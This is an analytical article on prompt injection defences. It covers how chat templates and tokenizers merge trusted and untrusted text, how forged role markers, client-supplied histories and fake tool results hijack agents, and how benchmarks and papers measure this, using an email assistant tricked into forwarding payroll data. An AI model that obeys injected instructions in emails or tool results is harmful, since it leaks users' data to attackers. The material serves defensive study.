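# Structural defences against prompt injection: what separating system, user and tool text can and cannot stop

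## How a prompt is assembled and where untrusted text enters

Prompt injection is text from a source without authority that makes a language model act as if a party with authority had given an instruction. The problem arises in applications built on models, where the model continues a single text that the application has assembled from several sources: the developer's rules, the user's request, and any emails, web pages or files the system has fetched. A structural defence keeps these pieces separate by using fixed code, rather than the model, to determine where each piece goes and how its origin is labelled. What such a defence can stop depends on how the application's list of messages becomes the sequence of numbers the model processes.

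### From messages to tokens

An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with content and a role, which is a label that shows the message's source. Most formats have a *system* role for standing rules (the "system prompt"), a *user* role for the person's requests, an *assistant* role for the model's own output and a *tool* role for what an outside program returned. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024), a public account of how OpenAI's models should behave, states that the application always sets the role and the model never does. The roles are also ranked, and models are trained to follow this ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, when instructions conflict.

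A chat template, a fixed format specific to each model, turns the list of messages into a single sequence, with role markers showing where each message begins and ends. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind the Transformers software library, compares two models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. One wraps each user message in a pair of instruction tags, and the other puts a tag with the speaker's role before every message. Both models perform drastically worse when given the other's format. A template usually ends with the marker that opens an assistant message. If the developer leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Training has taught the model what kind of text follows the marker, but nothing in the program forces the model to produce it.

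Next the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in the model's vocabulary. A few tokens are reserved for marking structure. In the harmony format, which OpenAI built for its open-weight gpt-oss models, token 200006 opens a message, 200008 separates the message's header from its content, and 200007 closes the message. A user's question therefore reaches the model as 200006, the token for the word "user", 200008, the tokens of the question, 200007. The token for "user" is an ordinary one that marks a role only because of its position between reserved tokens. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) describes the result as "one flat sequence of token identifiers", with the template's trusted text and the untrusted content of messages interleaved.

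Model families can use entirely different marker sequences for the same role (*The Self-Correction Illusion*, 2026), and some hand-built prompts have no reserved tokens at all. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) includes formats that mark roles with ordinary typed text, such as "Human:" or a Markdown heading. Rashidi also models a common shortcut in which the application fills in a template with several roles, renders it to one string and sends that string as a single user message. This puts the developer's rules inside the user message, next to the text they should govern.

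Tools add a loop to this process. When a model needs something from outside, it generates a tool call, which is a message addressed to a named function, with the arguments. The message ends with a reserved token at which the application stops generation. The application then runs the function, wraps the output in a new message called the tool result, appends it to the prompt and has the model continue. In harmony, the tool result has the function's name where the role name would otherwise go. Whatever the function returned is now part of the same sequence as the system prompt.

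### An email assistant

Consider an email assistant for office staff. Its developer has written a system prompt. The user has installed one skill, a package of written instructions that an agent loads to perform a kind of task (an agent being a system in which a model chooses tool calls); this skill covers expense claims and comes from a public collection. There is also a settings file with the user's preferences, which the assistant can edit on request and which the application copies into the system message at the start of each session. One morning the user asks about the day's mail, and a stranger has written overnight. Just before the model composes its answer, the prompt looks like this:

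| Span, in order | Role | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens a system message | none | chat template |
| "You are an email assistant. Summarise and draft mail for the account's owner." | system | developer |
| "Ask before sending mail outside the company." | system | settings file |
| "To file an expense, find the receipt and note amount, date and supplier." | system | author of the skill |
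| Markers that close the system message and open a user message | none | chat template |
| "Does anything in today's mail need an answer?" | user | user |
| Markers that close the user message and open an assistant message | none | chat template |
| A call to the function that reads the inbox | assistant | model |
| Markers that end the call and open a tool result | none | chat template and application |
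| "The March payroll figures are attached." | tool | colleague |
| A greeting, then a request to forward the payroll mail to an outside address | tool | attacker |
| Markers that close the tool result and open an assistant message | none | chat template |

The column of roles makes far fewer distinctions than the column of sources. The system role contains text from three parties, including a stranger who published a skill. A single tool result contains emails from both the colleague and the attacker, with no marker between them. In other applications, the user role can also mix sources. OpenAI's 2024 definition of that role covers input from end users but also makes it "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", so a stranger's document could arrive under the user's label.

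In deterministic composition, fixed code assembles the prompt and assigns each text its place and role according to its source, never its content. The code can separate only the sources that the developer thought to distinguish. If an application gives every installed skill the "system" role, a malicious skill will get that role too.

### Ways in, and what an attacker may want

In a direct injection, the user is the attacker. A user of the email assistant might type that the developer's rules no longer apply and ask for the system prompt word for word. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker plants the instruction, without using the application, in material that the system reads, such as a web page, email, file or tool result.

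Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and catalogued its routes. An attacker can plant text on a page that a search will retrieve, or email it to someone whose assistant processes the inbox. In their tests, web page text that human visitors could not see influenced the Bing chatbot in Microsoft's browser when it read the page. They also list a route that no scheme of roles handles well, in which the user copies a passage from the attacker's site and pastes it into the chat. The application labels the passage as user text because it came through the user's input, even though the attacker wrote it.

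The stranger in the example tries the simplest attack, asking for the payroll figures in an email and hoping the model will treat a sentence in a tool result as a task. Attackers can also have four more ambitious goals, each involving a different part of the structure.

An attacker may want to rewrite the system prompt, which strictly means inserting text into the span that holds the developer's rules, or removing those rules. If the application builds that span from a constant, no email can change it. An email may still make the model act as though the rules had changed. Both cases look the same to the user, but only an actual change to the system prompt is a fault in the assembly code that can be fixed there.

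An attacker can pose as another role by putting text in the mail that looks like the end of a tool result and the start of a new message from the user or the system. This text may copy the model's role markers exactly or only roughly.

Skill hijacking uses a skill's text, description or loading process to make the agent serve an attacker. An attacker who controls the expenses skill does not need to smuggle in or forge instructions, because the application loads the skill's text as instructions by design.

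Changing a stored policy is the slowest of the four. An agent's policy is the set of standing rules that govern it: the system prompt, permission settings, instruction files and stored memory. Suppose the stranger's email gets the assistant to delete the line telling it to ask before sending mail outside the company. This may do no damage at first, but in the next session the application copies the altered file into the system message, where a change that came from an untrusted email has the same standing as the other rules. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described a version of this in which an injection persists across sessions because the system copies it into memory.

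### Why SQL has a boundary and a prompt has none

The security company Preamble reported the weakness in GPT-3 privately on 3 May 2022 and made its report public on 22 September, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). On 12 September, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), though the phrase had also appeared in a tweet that May. He was responding to examples by Riley Goodside, who had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence that was itself an order to ignore the translation request. GPT-3 followed that order, even when Goodside warned at length in the prompt that the text might contain such tricks.

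Willison pointed out that developers were building products on GPT-3 by appending the user's text to their own instructions, and that web programmers had made the same mistake with databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a careless program builds its query by pasting a username between two quotation marks. If an attacker enters a username that contains a quotation mark followed by a command to delete the table, the quotation mark ends the name early and the database runs the command.

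Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder and supplies the username separately. The database's parser uses a fixed grammar to determine which parts of a command are operations and which are values. Whatever fills the placeholder is a value, and no characters in it, including quotation marks, can turn it into an operation. Willison wanted the same for prompts, with one parameter for the instructions and others for blocks of data. He noted in an update to his post that one GPT-3 model already took "instruction" and "input" as separate parameters, and that injections in the input still worked. Four days after the original post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

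Role-marked chat formats became a standard part of commercial development soon afterwards. OpenAI opened its ChatGPT model to developers on 1 March 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its ChatGPT and Whisper models available via cloud APIs* (2023). TechTarget's *ChatGPT API sets stage for new wave of enterprise apps* reported that the new service took a sequence of messages with metadata instead of a single block of text, in a format named Chat Markup Language (ChatML). This superficially resembles the separation Willison had wanted, with instructions in one field and data in another. Six weeks after the launch, he added a note to his old post saying that parameterised prompts were extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

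The reason lies in what a model computes. Given tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it produces a probability for every possible next token,

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n),$$

and the application picks one and repeats. A role marker is one more $x_i$ in that list. It can shift the probabilities a great deal, because training has paired it with certain continuations, but so can any other token, including those in the stranger's mail. There is no earlier stage at which a parser has sorted the tokens into operations and values, and no later one that refuses to act on a value.

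David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, worries that engineers who hear "injection" will expect a fix like the one for SQL injection. In his December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he prefers to compare the problem to a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party manipulates into using its privileges. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should limit what it can do when an attack succeeds.

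This argument is about guarantees. A model could still learn to tell instructions from data very well, though how well is an empirical question. Half of the SQL remedy also still applies. The template and the tokenizer are ordinary programs, so a developer can in principle prove, for instance, that no character of an email ever ends up in the system message. But the other half, the database's inability to execute a value, has no counterpart in a language model.

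### What an attack success rate counts

When researchers cannot prove that a defence works, they measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model or agent does what the injected text asks. In a simple test from Rashidi's experiments, the injected text asks for a random string that occurs nowhere in the harmless material, so the attack has succeeded if the string appears in the output. Each rate applies only to a particular model, attack and goal. When the template inserted the attacker's text unaltered, GPT-3.5 Turbo printed the string in 97% of trials but revealed a secret that the rules protected in only 33%. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never did either.

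An attack on an agent succeeds when the agent carries out the attacker's action. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests, each requiring a tool that returns outside content, with 62 attacker instructions, for 1,054 test cases. Thirty of the attacker instructions aim to cause direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door. The other 32 aim to steal data, and succeed only if the agent both fetches the data and sends it off. Each case has a base version and an "enhanced" version, which adds a fixed sentence before the attacker's instruction telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. For GPT-4 prompted to alternate between reasoning and tool calls, the attack success rate was 23.6% in the base version and 47.0% in the enhanced one. For a GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for tool calls, the rates were 6.6% and 7.1%.

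InjecAgent makes simplifications that affect these numbers. It assumes the agent has already made the right tool call for the user, gives it one poisoned tool response and measures what it does next. In data-theft attacks, GPT-4 generates the stolen data used in the second step. Zhan and colleagues also calculate their main attack success rates over valid outputs only, because weak models often produce unusable ones. If 100 attempts yield 50 valid outputs and 20 successful attacks, the rate is 40% over valid outputs and 20% over all attempts.

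In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead built four working environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each contains data that the agent's tools can read and change. Every user task is paired with every injection task in the same environment. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 cases, and the four environments together have 97 user tasks and 629 cases. The attacker's text is placed where a third party could really have put it, in an email body or a file, and where the user's task leads the agent to read it. Ordinary code then inspects the environment to judge the outcome. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

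AgentDojo has three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases where the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effect. The targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases where the attacker achieves their goal. For the email assistant, the code would check whether the answer identified the right email and whether the outbox contained a message to the stranger's address.

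The utility scores help show whether a low attack success rate reflects resistance to attack or a lack of ability. An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, and a weak one may attempt the attacker's task and fail. Debenedetti and colleagues give such failures as a likely reason why the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack. Even the best agents completed fewer than 66% of the tasks with no attack present, and attacks succeeded against them in fewer than 25% of cases. Those figures are now dated, but researchers still use the benchmark. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers in the four environments, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 task combinations.

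Both benchmarks plant the attacker's text in tool results and check for actions in outside applications, such as a payment, a message or a booking. As first published, neither gives the agent skills to load or standing rules of its own that it could edit. An email assistant could therefore score well on both even though neither had tested its expenses skill or its settings file.

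## What fixed composition guarantees before the model runs

A proof about the code that assembles the prompt can cover every possible email without running a model, whereas a benchmark such as AgentDojo tests only the emails that someone thought to write.

### Four properties of a composition function

Suppose every piece of text reaches the assembly code with a label for its source. The input is then a list of pairs $(s_i, t_i)$, where $s_i$ is a source such as "developer" or "inbox" and $t_i$ is any string. A composition function $C$ turns the list into messages, each with a role $r$ and content $c$:

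$$C\big((s_1,t_1),\dots,(s_n,t_n)\big)=\big((r_1,c_1),\dots,(r_m,c_m)\big).$$

The system text should not vary with untrusted input. If $T$ stands for the trusted pieces, $u$ and $u'$ for any two untrusted texts, and $\mathrm{sys}$ for the content of the system messages, then

$$\mathrm{sys}(C(T,u))=\mathrm{sys}(C(T,u')).$$

Fixed composition prevents text in the mail from rewriting the system prompt. A developer can test this by assembling the prompt many times with the same rules and random strings in place of the mail, then comparing the system messages byte for byte. To prove it, the developer checks in the code that no untrusted variable flows into those messages.

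A text's role should depend only on its source. A fixed table $\rho$ assigns the role $r=\rho(s)$ from the source $s$, regardless of the text $t$. The sender of an email then cannot raise the email's role by, for example, including a structured field that names a role, which careless code might otherwise copy into the message.

Content should not be able to create a message boundary. The number of messages and the order of their roles depend only on the list of sources, so replacing any $t_i$ changes only the content of one message. This prevents an attacker from closing a message early and opening a forged one.

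The server should also hold the conversation history. Let $h_k$ be the history after $k$ turns, $t$ the user's new text, and $y$ the messages that the model and its tools add in reply. The server computes

$$h_{k+1}=h_k \cdot (\text{user},t)\cdot y$$

and accepts only $t$ from the client, the program on the user's side. A client then cannot invent earlier messages.

Suppose the developer of the email assistant builds one long string: the rules, a heading for the mail, the mail, a heading for the user's question, and the question. The application sends the whole string as the system prompt. The system prompt is no longer fixed, because it changes with each email. Only the headings divide the string, and they are ordinary text, so the stranger can copy the second heading into an email and follow it with a question of their own.

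The table still follows the rule that source alone decides the role, but it gives every source, including the stranger, the system role. It must therefore meet a further condition, that no source receives a role above its authority. Real applications break this condition. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 plugins that add chatbots to public websites and found that seven insert text retrieved from the site as system messages. In local tests, the scrapers of 15 plugins collected third-party text, such as customer reviews, along with the owner's pages.

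With separate messages, the developer's rules go into the system message, the question into a user message and the email into a tool message. Swapping one email for another changes only the content of the tool message, where the stranger's copied heading is ordinary text. But the system message still contains the expenses skill and the settings file, and the proof covers only the sources the developer counted as untrusted. If text from an email gets into the settings file, it reaches the system message in the next session. The boundary property also holds, so far, only for a list of messages in memory. Whether it still holds after conversion into tokens depends on how the tokenizer treats a role marker typed into a message.

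### Why the guarantee ends at the model's input

No property of the composition function alone can guarantee a safe outcome, because two models can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose a function with all four properties builds the prompt $x(u)$ around an untrusted email $u$. When $u$ is the stranger's email, a model that treats tool text as material to summarise does not forward the payroll figures, but a model that carries out requests it finds in tool text does.

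A developer might want to require that the model's output not depend on the email at all:

$$p(y \mid x(u)) = p(y \mid x(u')) \quad\text{for all } u,u'.$$

If an email assistant's output did not depend on the contents of the inbox, a stranger could not influence it by sending a message, but the assistant also could not tell the user whether any of today's mail needs an answer. The mail has to affect what the summary mentions without affecting where the assistant sends things. The composition code cannot enforce that distinction because it finishes before the model runs. Designs that keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses tool calls avoid the problem by changing which text each model receives.

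### HTML escaping in place of separation

Some developers insert untrusted text into a template and rely on the templating engine to make it safe. Rashidi tested this with Handlebars, the default prompt-template format in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel library. A Handlebars slot written with three braces inserts a value unaltered. A slot with two braces, which the documentation presents as the safe default, first applies HTML escaping. This escaping, designed to protect web pages rather than prompts, replaces angle brackets, ampersands, quotation marks and equals signs with codes that a browser displays without executing.

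Rashidi compared six families of role markers, plus a control in which the attacker's text is a bare instruction with no markers. For each family, Rashidi ran the markers an attacker would need through the escaping function and counted how many kinds survived byte for byte. This test is deterministic and involves no model. The table shows the survival rates alongside the results for GPT-4o mini in attacks meant to make the model abandon its task and print a chosen string.

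| Family | Characters that form the markers | Survival rate | Attack success, unaltered slot | Attack success, escaped slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | none | n/a | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | hash signs | 1.00 | 88% | 88% |
| Human and Assistant labels | colons | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | square and angle brackets | 0.33 | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML | angle brackets | 0.00 | 15% | 10% |
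| Llama 3 | angle brackets | 0.00 | 56% | 12% |
| XML-style tags | angle brackets | 0.00 | 94% | 75% |

Escaping therefore protects a prompt only if its role markers happen to use the same characters as HTML. Rashidi concludes that three of the seven families get no protection, but according to the survival rates, only two marker families pass through unchanged. Llama 2's markers survive in part, and the bare instruction has no markers to escape.

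The experiment used 16 scenarios from eight kinds of application, email triage among them. Each scenario had a legitimate task, one slot for untrusted text, and a secret string that the developer's rules told the model never to reveal. Seven families, two kinds of slot, two attacker goals and 16 scenarios make 448 attack prompts. Another 32 harmless prompts bring the total to 480, and three runs on each of four models give 5,760 trials. No harmless prompt ever produced the attacker's string or the secret. Averaged over families, the attack success rates were:

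| Model | Chosen string, unaltered | Chosen string, escaped | Secret, unaltered | Secret, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% | 35% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of slot, and newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.1 mini was about as easy to hijack as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Where a bare instruction already succeeds almost every time, removing the forged markers can hardly lower the rate. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate had much room to fall only for the Llama 2 family, where it dropped from 88% to 52%. Of the eight overall comparisons, only the string-printing ones for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini reached statistical significance. Even those tests somewhat overstate significance, as Rashidi acknowledges, because they count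 three runs of an identical prompt as independent trials.

Comparisons between marker families are harder to interpret. A bare instruction hijacked GPT-4o mini in 88% of trials, but one with forged ChatML markers did so in only 15%. Rashidi takes this to mean that the model does not treat ChatML markers inside a message as authoritative. But in that condition each family's markers also wrapped the developer's own rules, and the model may have followed those rules more closely because they were in ChatML markers. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

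All of these rates come from prompts flattened into a single user message, while the real system message said only that the model was a helpful assistant. The developer's rules therefore had no higher role than the attacker's text, and the markers reached the model as typed characters. Rashidi expects escaping to matter more on servers that convert typed markers into reserved tokens, and calls the measured risk a conservative lower bound there. That is a reasonable guess, but no trial tested it. No trial put the untrusted document in its own message either, so the attack rates cannot be carried over to an email assistant that does.

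### History supplied by the client

A model keeps no memory of a conversation between calls, so the application resends the earlier messages at every turn. Whoever stores those messages can change them. Of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined, eight, used by about 8,000 websites, keep the history in the visitor's browser, which returns all or part of it with each request. None of the eight checks whether the history has been altered, so a visitor can edit the request and insert an assistant message that the model never wrote. In seven of them, the visitor can also insert a system message, which the model reads alongside the real one.

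Kaya and colleagues tried this on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, to collect the sites' system prompts for study. An ordinary user message asking for the prompt worked on 1% of sites. A forged system message worked on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. These figures are approximate because the researchers couldn't see the true prompts and had to judge by hand whether a reply looked like one, but misjudgement could hardly explain so large a gap. The plugin's developer fixed the fault after they reported it.

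The laboratory tests used 11 commercial models set up to sell water bottles and tried three attack goals, ten times in each setting. The attacker tried to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, write computer code, or misuse a notification tool by posting the attacker's link to a company-wide channel. The ranges below cover three system prompts of different strictness. Forged system messages apply only to the five OpenAI models, because the other two providers accept only one system message.

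| Goal | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | User message only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 54–60% | 38–42% | 0–28% |
| Write code | 24–98% | 15–59% | 0–10% |
| Misuse the notification tool | 30–60% | 48–71% | 37–38% |

A server that holds the history confines the attacker to the last column. Attacks on the first two goals then almost never succeed with either of the two stricter system prompts. On average, more than a third of tool misuse attempts still succeed, but the rate varies widely between models. Although the composition was equally correct for all of them, the three Gemini models obeyed the user message every time, while the OpenAI models did so in at most 2% of runs.

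*Trojan Horse Prompting* (2025) argues that forged assistant messages work because safety training teaches a model to be wary of what users say but typically not of statements labelled as its own, and because the model cannot tell a genuine record from a forgery. The second reason is certainly right, since the model receives the tokens and has no other record to compare them with. The first is too sweeping to fit the results of Kaya and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 4 never revealed its prompt or wrote code after a forged assistant message but misused the notification tool every time.

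An attacker can fabricate tool results too. In *From Recon to Free Flights* (2026), Amit, a researcher at Akamai, describes a hypothetical travel agent whose rules forbid confirming a booking unless the conversation contains a successful payment. The attacker inserts a fake payment result into the conversation, so the model confirms the booking. The example is an illustration, not a measured attack, but any system that keeps its evidence of payment only in the prompt has this weakness. Amit recommends that the booking service look up the transaction in its own database. The email assistant needs a similar check for its rule about asking before it sends mail outside the company. If the user's approval exists only as a message in the history, anyone who can edit the history can forge it. The server should record the approval separately, and the function that sends mail should check that record.

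Where the client must carry the history, the server can attach an authentication code computed with a secret key. A plain hash, a short digest of the text that anyone can compute, would not help there because the client could alter the history and compute a new one. A plain hash does help if the server keeps it. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) describes such a check. The server stores a digest of the history after each turn, computes it again before the next turn, and restores the last clean copy if the two differ. With a hash function for which nobody can find two texts with the same digest, the check catches every alteration and never flags an unaltered history.

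In their tests, the check caught all 126 altered histories with each model and raised no false alarms. The check reads only bytes, so changing the model cannot change its result. Given the proof, the tests mostly confirm that they wrote the program correctly. The proof assumes that the attacker can alter the history but not the stored digest. Giovanny and colleagues also state that the check shows only that the history is unaltered, not that its contents are true. If the assistant fetches the stranger's email in the ordinary way, the email becomes part of the genuine history, and the digest will match at every later turn.

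### Checking segments by priority

Since the source of each segment is known, the application could also inspect segments before they reach the model and reject any that exceed their authority. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) presents a gateway built on this idea. The gateway stores each segment's text, role, priority and origin, and ranks system text highest, followed by developer text, user text and retrieved documents.

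The gateway makes three checks on user text and retrieved documents. It scores them for suspicious phrases, though a high score alone does not block a request. It looks for labels that imitate a privileged role, and may remove them. It then searches for forbidden patterns, such as a phrase telling the model to disregard what came before. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of forbidden patterns, the gateway blocks a lower-priority segment $x$ when

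$$\exists f\in\mathcal{F}: f\subseteq x$$

and the request also contains a system or developer segment. But the defender supplies a system prompt with every request, so this last condition is always true. Priority only decides which segments the gateway searches. The gateway never compares a document with the rules it might contradict, and what remains is a list of banned phrases.

In the email assistant example, the stranger's polite request to forward the payroll mail matches none of the patterns that Alam and colleagues publish. But the gateway would block a coworker's email that warned staff about prompt injection and quoted a typical phrase, because the phrase would match one of the patterns.

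Alam and colleagues report that the gateway intercepted all 100 attacks and stopped none of the 50 harmless requests, with a median delay of 0.04 milliseconds. They wrote all the attacks and requests themselves. Even if these had been random samples of real traffic, the results would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6% and a miss rate of up to about 3%. They also counted an attack as intercepted if the gateway only removed its role labels, although the rest of the text then goes on to the model. They did not test the gateway with a model, so the results cannot show how many attacks would have succeeded with or without it. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only what happens at the gateway and that paraphrased attacks may get through.

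An experiment by Giovanny and colleagues suggests that paraphrasing an attack can get it past a filter. They tested filters against messages that order a model to accept a false claim. When the orders had the usual form of an override, the models accepted the claim in 0.0% of cases. When the same orders were paraphrased, the models accepted it in 47.7% to 49.5% of cases, about as often as with no filter. The filters had raised no false alarms on harmless sessions, so a lack of false alarms is poor evidence that a filter catches many attacks.

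Giovanny and colleagues also argue informally that no check outside the model can catch such orders without false alarms. They consider two differently worded prompts with the same effect on the model and conclude that a detector cannot tell them apart without running the model. This argument fails as stated, because a detector can use the difference in wording. A narrower argument works. "Forward the payroll mail to this address" is a legitimate request when the user types it and an attack when a stranger emails it. A filter that receives only the text must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. A filter that also receives the source could treat them differently, which is a good reason to keep the labels. Within an email, it would still have to distinguish attempts to command the assistant from requests the user would want to hear about.

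### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a value computed from a text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check that the holder of the secret key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. Suppose the server signs the stranger's email on arrival, together with the label "tool". If a later program changes the label to "user", the signature will no longer be valid. Signing therefore preserves the role that the first program assigned when segments move between several agents or sit in shared storage, but it doesn't remove the stranger's request from the email.

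Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, combine signatures with limits on what an agent may do. The user's request is the root of a chain. Each further instruction that the agent writes for itself or a tool is a derived prompt, signed with the agent's key and linked to the signatures of its parent and the root. Every prompt also has a policy with a set $A$ of allowed resources, a set $D$ of denied ones, and constraints such as read-only access. When one prompt derives another, the system computes

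$$A_{\text{child}}=A_{\text{parent}}\cap A_{\text{requested}},\qquad D_{\text{child}}=D_{\text{parent}}\cup D_{\text{requested}}$$

and keeps the stricter of the constraints. A checkpoint at each tool verifies the signature and the policy before the tool runs.

A derived prompt can therefore never gain permissions. Any resource open to the child lies in $A_{\text{child}}$, hence in $A_{\text{parent}}$, and lies outside $D_{\text{child}}$, hence outside $D_{\text{parent}}$. The parent could therefore use it too, and the same argument applies at each step of the chain. Three of the four theorems state this result or its consequences for denied resources. The fourth limits the length of the chain, and it holds because the checkpoint rejects anything longer. The mathematics is elementary and sound. In the email assistant example, a root policy that denies all mail outside the company would stop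 the payroll figures from reaching the stranger even if the model were completely deceived. The four composition properties cannot offer this protection, because they concern only the model's input, while the checkpoint acts on what the model tries to do.

In Rajagopalan and Rao's algorithm, the agent's key signs every derived prompt, so a prompt that the model wrote because an email told it to has a valid signature and a valid chain behind it. The paper is therefore wrong to list signature verification as the defence against injection, and to claim that breaking the defence requires breaking cryptographic primitives and not "clever prompt engineering". In its example of an injected request for a credentials file, the attack fails because the policy denies any file whose name contains "credential". An attacker could request a file that the policy allows without breaking any signature.

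The same applies to their protection for the agent's memory. After each step, the system computes a new digest from the previous one, the signature on the tool call and the tool's result:

$$H_{n+1}=\mathrm{SHA256}(H_n\,\|\,\sigma\,\|\,\textit{result}).$$

Inserting a message into the record later breaks the chain, and sequence numbers stop an attacker from reusing an old signed request. But a stranger's email arrives as the result of an authorised call to read the inbox, so it is a valid part of the chain.

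They report "100% detection with zero false positives" across six categories of attack that they call exhaustive. They give one representative attack for each category, do not say how many attacks they ran, and leave the full evaluation to a later appendix. The claim is weakest for rephrased attacks, where a language model or custom model scores how far a derived prompt has drifted from the user's original request. They describe this layer as advisory in one table and list its guarantee as cryptographic in another. Cryptography can show that the original request is authentic, but not that the model has judged the drift correctly, even if the same pair of prompts always gets the same score.

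Elsewhere in the paper, Rajagopalan and Rao state the limits more carefully. The system does not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions, and it cannot ensure that a policy is complete. These limits routinely apply to the email assistant, because some of its users need to write to customers and suppliers. A policy that lets them send mail outside the company will also let the assistant send the payroll figures to the stranger, and all the signatures will be valid.

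## Audits of tokenizers: whether plain text can write a role marker

Suppose the email assistant runs on gpt-oss and the stranger types its role markers into the email as plain text: the string that closes a message, the string that opens a new one, the word "user", the string that ends the header, and then the request to forward the payroll mail. The composition code correctly puts all of this inside one tool message. But on its default settings, the tokenizer turns the text into 200007, 200006, the token for "user", 200008 and the tokens of the request. The model therefore receives a tool message followed by a user message, just as if the real user had made the request.

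### From typed characters to a reserved token

The fault arises because the usual software converts messages into a string before converting that string into tokens. Mistral, a French AI company, describes the Transformers library as working this way. In the string, the template's markers and the stranger's copies consist of the same characters, with no record of who wrote them. The tokenizer searches the string for every marker listed in a table of added tokens and replaces each match with the marker's reserved identifier. The subword model, which cuts ordinary text into fragments, then processes the rest. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the library's documentation, lists keeping special tokens whole among the tokenizer's tasks, and templates rely on this because they write their own markers as text.

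Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relayed a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about plain text being read as role markers, and gave an example from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The marker that opens an assistant message normally becomes the single token 32001. With the `split_special_tokens` option, which Hugging Face added in August 2023, the same characters become six ordinary tokens: 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958. Both versions decode to the same text. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that a text log of the prompt therefore cannot show which version the model received.

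Yang and colleagues state what a safe tokenizer must satisfy. Let $C$ be the set of reserved identifiers that the template writes, and let $E$ be the encoder that converts message content. An attacker cannot forge a marker if

$$E(t)\cap C=\varnothing\quad\text{for every text } t.$$

The ordinary token for "user" lies outside $C$, so an email may contain it. A single string is enough to refute the condition.

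### The audit

Yang and colleagues started from the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public model hub. They dropped 120 with no chat template and 24 whose tokenizer would not load without running the repository's own code, leaving 256. To find each model's control tokens, they rendered sample conversations and noted which added tokens the template produced. They then placed the text of those tokens in a user message, either alone, in a sentence, padded, repeated, between line breaks or in variant Unicode forms.

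All 256 tokenizers in the audit turned a typed role marker into its reserved token. Willison had hoped that the library's function for applying chat templates would handle the problem, though he asked for confirmation. With that function, typed text could still forge a role marker in 99.6% of the tokenizers.

With `split_special_tokens` on, 56.6% were still forgeable. The option splits only those added tokens that the tokenizer's table marks as special. The tokenizer still matches the others as whole units and gives no error message. In 56.2% of the repositories, at least one control token is registered as not special, most often a tag around tool calls, tool results or the model's reasoning. An email assistant with the option on may therefore stop a stranger from opening a new user message with reserved tokens, but still let them close the tool result and open a fake one.

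The share of forgeable tokenizers varies widely by developer. The option left 84.7% of 59 Qwen tokenizers forgeable, 81.8% of Nvidia's 11 and 72.2% of DeepSeek's 18, but none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI. Because many popular repositories are variants of one model, a count by repository could exaggerate the effect of a single developer's choice. A second census, by Zhan, Song and colleagues, avoids this by grouping 400 chat models into 67 configurations whose tokenizers behave identically. In 33 configurations, about half the total, the option left at least one tool or reasoning marker that an attacker could write. These covered 255 models, and in only four could an attacker also write a role marker.

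### Nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues propose building the token sequence by two separate routes. For message content, they copy the tokenizer, empty its table of added tokens, remove a later step that inserts sentence markers, and reload it. The subword model and its vocabulary stay the same. A reserved token keeps its identifier and learned vector but no longer has a text form that this encoder can recognise, hence the term "nameless".

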